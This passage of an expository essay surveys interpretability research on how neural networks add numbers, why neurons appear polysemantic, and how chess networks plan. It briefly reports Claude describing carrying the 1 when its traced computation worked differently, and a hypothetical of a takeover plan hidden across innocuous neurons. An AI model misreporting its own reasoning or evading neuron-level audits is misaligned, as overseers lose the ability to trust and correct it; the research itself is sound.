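The network changed methods because of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. The formula needs smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never changed methods. Networks given enough training pairs learned to handle new pairs without the delay.

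So for about 8,000 passes, the general method was already forming inside the network, while anyone looking only at test scores would have thought it was just memorising.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks with almost the same design learn to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with 59 numbers and named the method above the "clock". The clock multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other, as in cos a × cos b. A transformer can do this through attention, a mechanism that sets how much information to pass on from each part of the input. In one network, the researchers fixed attention at a constant level. This network also arranged the numbers in circles and got every answer right, but it used a method they call the "pizza".

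The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each of the other totals has its own line, so the network can find the total by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The areas closest to each line are shaped like slices of pizza. This method needs only averages and absolute values (numbers without their minus signs), which a network can compute easily without attention.

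The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

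This weakness also helped identify the method. A pizza network should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, whereas a clock network should not. On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the clock formula for about 75%. Comparing the two networks' final answers would have shown no difference, because both were always right.

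Small changes in design determined which method a network learned. As the researchers gradually restored attention, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Most used neither in a recognisable form. Only about a third of the single-layer networks passed a strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not establish how those networks add.

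Whether clock and pizza networks use the same method may depend on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. Similarly, each circle gives inexact information about the total, and only one answer fits all the circles well.

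A network can also look harder to interpret than it is when researchers analyze it with the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication multiply by adding exponents. Researchers had been breaking these networks' numbers down into waves suited to addition. Analyzed that way, the networks seemed to use every possible wave at once, which suggested a much less interpretable method than the one for addition. When the numbers are broken down into waves suited to multiplication, only a few waves stand out.

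This works like a table of logarithms. If the numbers wrap around at 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions in this list, 2 and 3. The answer is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 12 is 7 + 5. The method was tacit only in Budding's weaker sense, because it could be found with the right tools.

### Shortcuts that add up

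Language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them do arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to produce each answer immediately, as a single token.

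To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers ran it on one problem and replaced one part's activation with its activation from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this moved the answer towards 38, the part was important. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it could solve. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

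Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single number, for example whether the first number is even. Each neuron has a small effect, but the effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets a higher score from all three.

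Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because each problem also depends on several other patterns.

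The problems a model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, contrary to the researchers' first suspicion that models fail when too few neurons match a problem. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons together raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

They also examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training. The shortcuts built up gradually, with no sign of the change of method seen in the small network. An earlier method could have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic.

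The main weakness of this account is that people chose the patterns. The researchers counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the pattern predicted, so many labels may be only rough descriptions. They also acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and concluded that they use a form of the clock method. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

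Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models represent a number. They found four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and a straight line along which the numbers increase. A circle stretched out along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. If a model adds by rotation, it should add the angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, that gives:

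| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or close to it |

The last circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But consecutive numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the faster-turning circles help determine the last digit.

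To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the first number changed and inserted the activation that the helix formula predicts for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. A formula with the same number of terms, but based on powers of the number instead of circles, raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not affect the answer, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

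In GPT-J, attention in the early and middle layers mostly copies the two helices to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the middle layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but this is still a hypothesis. They have strong evidence for the inputs and outputs of that step but could not isolate the step itself. They also accept that a model may use the clock alongside other methods.

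### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the total ends in 5 is a simple shortcut, but it also detects a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to about 4,600 GPT-J neurons as combinations of waves. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The other 25% could come from shortcuts that waves describe badly, such as "the number starts with 9".

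The disagreement is about what makes the neurons work together. If they carry out a rotation, one procedure covers all pairs of numbers and the mistakes come from noise, whereas a loose collection of neurons may handle some pairs badly. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, which is consistent with both explanations.

Some later findings suggest more structure than the word "bag" implies. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the different digits of an answer, and showed that intervening on a group could selectively change its digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which sets out the evidence on both sides, mentions Levy and Geva's similar finding that models encode numbers digit by digit. This encoding would explain why models' wrong answers often differ from the right one in a single digit.

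But finding circles in a model's number representations does not prove that the model adds by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave patterns are universal in the number representations of language models, but that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how those patterns are organised. As with the clock and the pizza, the task alone does not determine the method. In models trained from scratch on addition, the way text was split into tokens determined whether wave patterns appeared at all. When each number was a single token, the result varied with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

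### 36 + 59 in Claude

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that it works along two paths at once, rather than recalling the answer from a memorised table of sums or adding the units and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for adding numbers of roughly those sizes, which leads to "the total is near 92". The other path deals only with the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which leads to "the total ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

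The estimate doesn't have to be very good. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95, while an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. Claude also doesn't need to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes it.

The feature for "6 + 9" is an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, much like the one people learn. The network needs this table as an intermediate step between the two numbers and a feature for their total. A unit that adds up separate contributions from two numbers, as the lender's neuron adds up income and missed payments, cannot detect a total in one step. Suppose a unit switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, because in both cases the contributions add up to more than zero. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 involve the same four contributions, so at least one of these pairs must also come out above zero and switch the unit on, although neither adds up to 5.

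Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rough sizes of the numbers, the estimate weakened but the last-digit path kept working. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The estimate still put the answer in the nineties, but the last digit now matched 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The account is therefore more reliable for predicting which part of the answer will change than for predicting the new digit.

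Claude also uses the "6 + 9" feature in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", Claude predicted 1998. An entry for last digits works in any context that calls for addition, unlike a memorised answer to "36 + 59".

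The two paths resemble the table of angles above, in that one part fixes the approximate size and another fixes the last digit. They also consist of simple features that each raise the scores of certain answers, as in the bag of heuristics. Claude's method thus combines an exact table for one-digit sums with an estimate. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described carrying the 1. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only part of the computation, even for a prompt this short.

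### Six months after August

In a later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the helix with individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 in the ordinary way and then converts 14 into February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not move six places round that circle, as the small networks would.

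The researchers showed this by moving activations between problems. When they inserted activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, activations from a question about months made the model complete an unrelated sum with the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. It sometimes gave 114 instead of 14, perhaps because sums about months never involve the hundreds digit.

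Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the total's position on one circle. For instance, the position on one circle indicates whether the total is odd or even, and the position on another indicates its last digit. The network uses the same 28 neurons for problems with months, weekdays and hours, and for plain sums.

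This largely reconciles the two accounts. Neurons with simple, repeating patterns together compute positions on the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. The researchers could also change the model's answers by altering the positions on these circles, for example from July to June. But they had to make the change ten times stronger than the model's own activity, which suggests that the circles do not completely control the answer.

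The study also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama got 82% of the month questions right when the interval was a year or less, and most errors came when the answer ran past December. With longer intervals, it often had the right total (30 for twenty months after October) but named the wrong month. For the month questions it got wrong, moving the activations into a plain sum produced the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but made an error converting the total into a month.

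### What to expect on an untested sum

The methods these networks use justify different expectations about sums that nobody has tested, even though all of the networks seem from outside to add by intuition. Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' network had little more than a list of about 3,800 answers, which didn't help with any other pair of numbers. The formula it learned later works for all 12,769 pairs. We can reasonably expect Claude to usually get the last digit right and some of its mistakes to be off by ten, because its table of one-digit sums is exact but its estimate can be wrong.

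*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism like the one in Llama is a reason to trust a model on new cases, as long as the mechanism still controls the output. Llama's wrong answers about months show why that condition matters. The model adds 20 and 10 correctly as a plain sum, but in a question about months it can have the same total and still name the wrong month. A test of plain sums would miss that error.

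## The neuron for cats and cars: how far a network's concepts can be read

Recognising a cat, unlike addition, has no known formula that researchers could look for inside a network, so they have had to examine the network's neurons one by one and work out what each responds to.

In 2020, a team led by Chris Olah reported that many neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, had recognisable roles. For example, detectors for wheels and windows fed into a detector for cars. But one neuron in a later layer responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) describes a similar neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

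Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. This makes a network harder to read, since a high activation in the cat-and-car neuron could mean that the picture shows a cat or a car.

### More concepts than neurons

For several years, the leading explanation was superposition, a theory that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in detail. On this theory, a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several unrelated combinations. Four neurons, for instance, can represent six concepts:

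| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for cats, cars and boats. A unit in the next layer can still pick out cats by computing neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 and setting negative results to zero. It outputs 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five.

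The scheme fails when two concepts occur together. A picture of a car beside a tree activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the cat unit outputs 1 although there is no cat. Superposition works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. Most pairs of concepts are like this. For example, few sentences mention both Texas and violins. A network could store many more concepts than it has neurons, because 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learned to store more features than they had neurons, as long as each feature was rare.

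*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things, with superposition, which is one explanation of it. A neuron may seem to mix unrelated things because people lack the concept that unites them. The discussion of that post gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, a physicist's measure of disorder. Its activation rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

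If superposition is why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, the grouping is arbitrary, and cats could just as well have shared a neuron with bread. Studying single neurons would then be mostly a waste of time until somebody had separated the concepts.

### Separating the concepts

Researchers tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to describe the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The procedure has five steps:

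1. Researchers run the original network on many inputs and record the activations in one layer. In the example above, a car gives (1, 0, 1, 0).
2. From these numbers, the autoencoder computes an activation for every feature on its list, which is usually several times longer than the list of neurons.
3. Each feature has its own pattern across the neurons. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by the feature's activation and adds up the results to rebuild the original numbers.
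4. Training reduces two things together: the error in the rebuilt numbers and a penalty on the total activation of the features.
5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the inputs that activate each feature most and give it a name.

The penalty separates the concepts. The autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0, 1, 0) from two features that each copy one neuron, both with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use one feature with the pattern (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and an activation of 1.41. All these patterns have a length of 1, so their activations can be compared directly, and the single feature, which stands for "car", incurs a smaller penalty. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, the penalty leaves only a very small fraction of the features active on any one input.

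*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of the image network. The method split some mixed neurons into clearer features and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered.

But a list of clear features may not describe anything the network has learned. Autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights often do about as well on the usual overall scores as those fitted to trained models. These scores measure how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how well short descriptions predict when a feature will be active. The results are similar possibly because the text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the word "Texas" a similar pattern of activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a clear "Texas" feature in a model that has learned nothing about Texas. Some features of trained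 models clearly do come from learning, but we can't tell which ones from a good average score.

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives other reasons why enthusiasm for autoencoders had faded by 2025. Different teams produced different lists of features for the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked just as well.

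### What cats and cars have in common

Nick Cammarata, a member of the 2020 team who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron. This time he asked what single thing they might all show, and within seconds he had an answer, a V shape. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the main evidence for superposition.

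The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool tables are good evidence for the V shape because a neuron that mixed cats and cars arbitrarily would not be expected to respond to them. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata has since clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The four-neuron table can be reinterpreted in the same way. If neuron 1 detects pointed fronts, that would explain why cats, cars and boats share it and why the other neurons are needed to tell them apart.

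The 2020 team had also found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. They took this for superposition, meaning that the dog neurons also stored information about cars, which later neurons could recover. This would require a later neuron to take the combination as input, as the cat unit does with neurons 1 and 2, but Cammarata says none does.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been readable. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added design improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and found 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several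 for different kinds of car. According to superposition, the smaller versions should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role spreads step by step to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything* quotes another of his examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses were encoded as strings of letters and digits. When decoded, they contained words with "pr", as did the Bengali when translated.

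A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different roles, so Cammarata counts them as two "neuron poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. For the older GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times gives a figure of about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

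These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Ignoring the weak responses leaves one job, but including them may raise the count to three. He calls the language-model audits preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis.

### What a neuron contributes

Nine months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features without relying on anyone's judgement of what a neuron means. The researchers counted how many of each they needed to explain a model's choice of verb. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars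 have".

The researchers selected the neurons with the most influence on the choice, held every other neuron at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference remained. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the preference disappears when every neuron is at its average. If the selected neurons alone give a difference of 3.8, they account for 95% of the preference. They also did the reverse, holding only the selected neurons at their averages. If a difference of 0.2 remains, the rest of the network accounts for 5%.

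About 200 neurons, out of several hundred thousand, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. It took about as many autoencoder features to do as well. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they measured a layer's output, which adds together the contributions of different neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoder features.

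This removes a major reason for using autoencoders, which take extra training and reproduce the original model imperfectly. But it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has a meaning people can recognise, because a small group of neurons could control the choice of verb even if all of them were polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, investigates what neurons mean by looking at what they make a language model more likely to output. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in Llama was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions have little in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and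 both times the neuron made "John" a more likely output.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can also contribute one thing when its activation is positive and something else when it is negative, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how many neurons represent two concepts. A neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got one wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

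We can also test written descriptions of neurons by checking their predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, did this for a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on neurons when they are strongly active, which is also when their roles are clearest.

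AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from almost anything else. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, word by word, with values a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair. The descriptions are good but incomplete, even for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

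### Is "do it yourself" the same job as "iy"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *I Can See Everything*, which regards the work as an important advance, adds that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

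The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Cammarata can count its responses as one job because each grew out of the one before. But the neuron's activity alone isn't enough to tell whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself", so later parts of the network need other neurons to distinguish them, just as they would under superposition. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for "Colorado" that is occasionally used for "tornado". Because the words are spelled alike, some people would call this one job and others two.

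Whether the groupings are arbitrary depends less on definitions. If they are arbitrary, knowing two of a neuron's meanings doesn't help you guess a third. The V shape shared by cats and cars does help, because it also fits pool tables. For a language neuron, researchers could write a description from half of the texts that activate it and check whether that description predicts the other half. A description written after seeing all the examples is weaker evidence, because an inventive person can find something in common between almost any two things.

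Cammarata's view is probably right about the cat-and-car neuron, and the three studies of language models make it hard to argue that most neurons are unreadable. The studies don't rule out superposition altogether. Combinations of neurons may still represent concepts that no single neuron does, and weak activations, which are harder to describe, may matter on unusual inputs.

### From Dallas to Austin

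Even if we knew what every neuron represented, we would not know why a model gave a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

The researchers identified features for Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Finding these features shows that information about Texas is present, but not that Claude uses it. Claude could have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas", with the Texas feature active only as a side effect.

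The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million autoencoder-like features replace Claude's neurons, and traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. They then tested the result on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals, and when they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", showing that Texas is a real intermediate step.

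The two-step method explains only part of the decision. The trace also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude combines the two steps with a shortcut. Some of the influence comes from "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement model and Claude, and nobody can interpret them.

The method also takes attention as given. It shows that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to Dallas. In a sentence that mentioned both Dallas and Oakland, the hardest part might be working out which city the question was about. If attention did this, the trace would leave out the most important step.

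Lindsey and colleagues say that their traces gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, for example, they found features for a rhyme word before Claude had started the line that ended with it. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

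Tracing has since come to require less computation. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama using the model's own neurons, which avoided the replacement model and its error nodes. They found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. Their method estimates the influence of every neuron in a single backward pass, while the older method needed ten in their tests. But it also holds attention fixed, and they tested it only on selected tasks, so it is unclear whether researchers can now explain more than a quarter of ordinary prompts.

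A short trace also explains only part of a decision. The 200 neurons in the verb experiment explain why Llama scores "are" above "is", but not why it predicts a verb at all, because neurons that raise both words' scores equally cancel out in the comparison. A full explanation would have to include those neurons too, and how they all affect one another. Even 200 neurons form 19,900 pairs. As with the decision trees made from networks, the full explanation might be too long for anyone to read, even if every part is readable.

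Nanda has a similar concern about safety. In an example the Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The example is fanciful, but it is a fair objection to checking a model one neuron at a time, since both labels would be correct and neither would raise suspicion.

Incomplete readings can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

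Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly shifted its priorities away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down completely into parts that people can understand. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write.

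One of the team's newer techniques looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the model can use these concepts flexibly in its internal reasoning. The concepts make up a small part of the model's processing, and most of the rest is automatic processing that the model can't report.

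## Chess and proof: trained judgement combined with search and checking

Chess programs and mathematicians can test a network's suggestions before anyone relies on them. A chess program can work out what would follow from a suggested move, and a proof checker can check each step of a suggested proof. These tests follow explicit rules, so people can understand how they work even when nobody can explain where the suggestion came from.

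### How AlphaZero divides the work

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game but no advice on how to play well. It combines a neural network with an explicit search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

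For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. A value of 1 means a certain win, 0 a draw and −1 a certain loss. The network produces both in one pass, without trying out any moves, much as a strong player forms a first impression.

The search then tests that initial judgement by playing out possible continuations. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have scored well so far and moves it has rarely tried. The network rates each new position the search reaches, and the rating counts towards the average score of the moves that led there.

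Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 10% to a quiet rook move. It rates the position after the capture at 0.4. The search then finds two replies that trap the capturing piece, and the network rates the resulting positions at −0.6 and −0.7 for the player who captured. The capture now averages −0.3. If the rook move still averages 0.1 after several replies, the search will spend most of its remaining time on it, and AlphaZero will probably play it.

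The search also helps to train the network. After each game, the training program moves the network's values towards the game's result, and its move probabilities towards the share of the search that each move received. If the rook move received 80% of the search, training raises the network's probability for that move from 10% towards 80%. The network learns to give a high probability immediately to moves that previously took a search to find, and a better network makes later searches more effective.

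Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, for 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish then rated positions with a weighted sum of human-chosen features, such as pawn structure and king safety, the same form of calculation as the lender's neuron. AlphaZero could examine far fewer positions because its network directed the search to the most promising ones.

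### Playing without search

Networks of this kind also play well without any search. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network alone reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network plays at the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess.

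DeepMind trained another network to imitate Stockfish's judgements. It reached 2895 in fast games on Lichess, but *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) cautions that its "grandmaster-level" play holds only against people, and that it did not fully match Stockfish. Search still makes a large difference at the top. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. (Those ratings come from games between computers, so they are not directly comparable with ratings on Lichess.)

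These networks can recognise some quite subtle patterns at a glance. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that identifies a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through, and finds the only move that draws.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network could play this well by recognising patterns in the current position. For example, it could learn to recognise that a knight attacking two pieces at once is often well placed, without considering what happens next. It could also have learned to work out later moves internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Leela.

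Jenner and colleagues needed positions that pattern recognition alone was unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the rook move. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

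Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered puzzle. Doing this to the third move's destination square in the tenth of Leela's 15 layers made Leela much less likely to choose the right first move, with an average effect equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, even the most influential other square had an effect equivalent only to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

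The researchers also found that one attention component in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Leela has about 1.5 million such numbers for each position.

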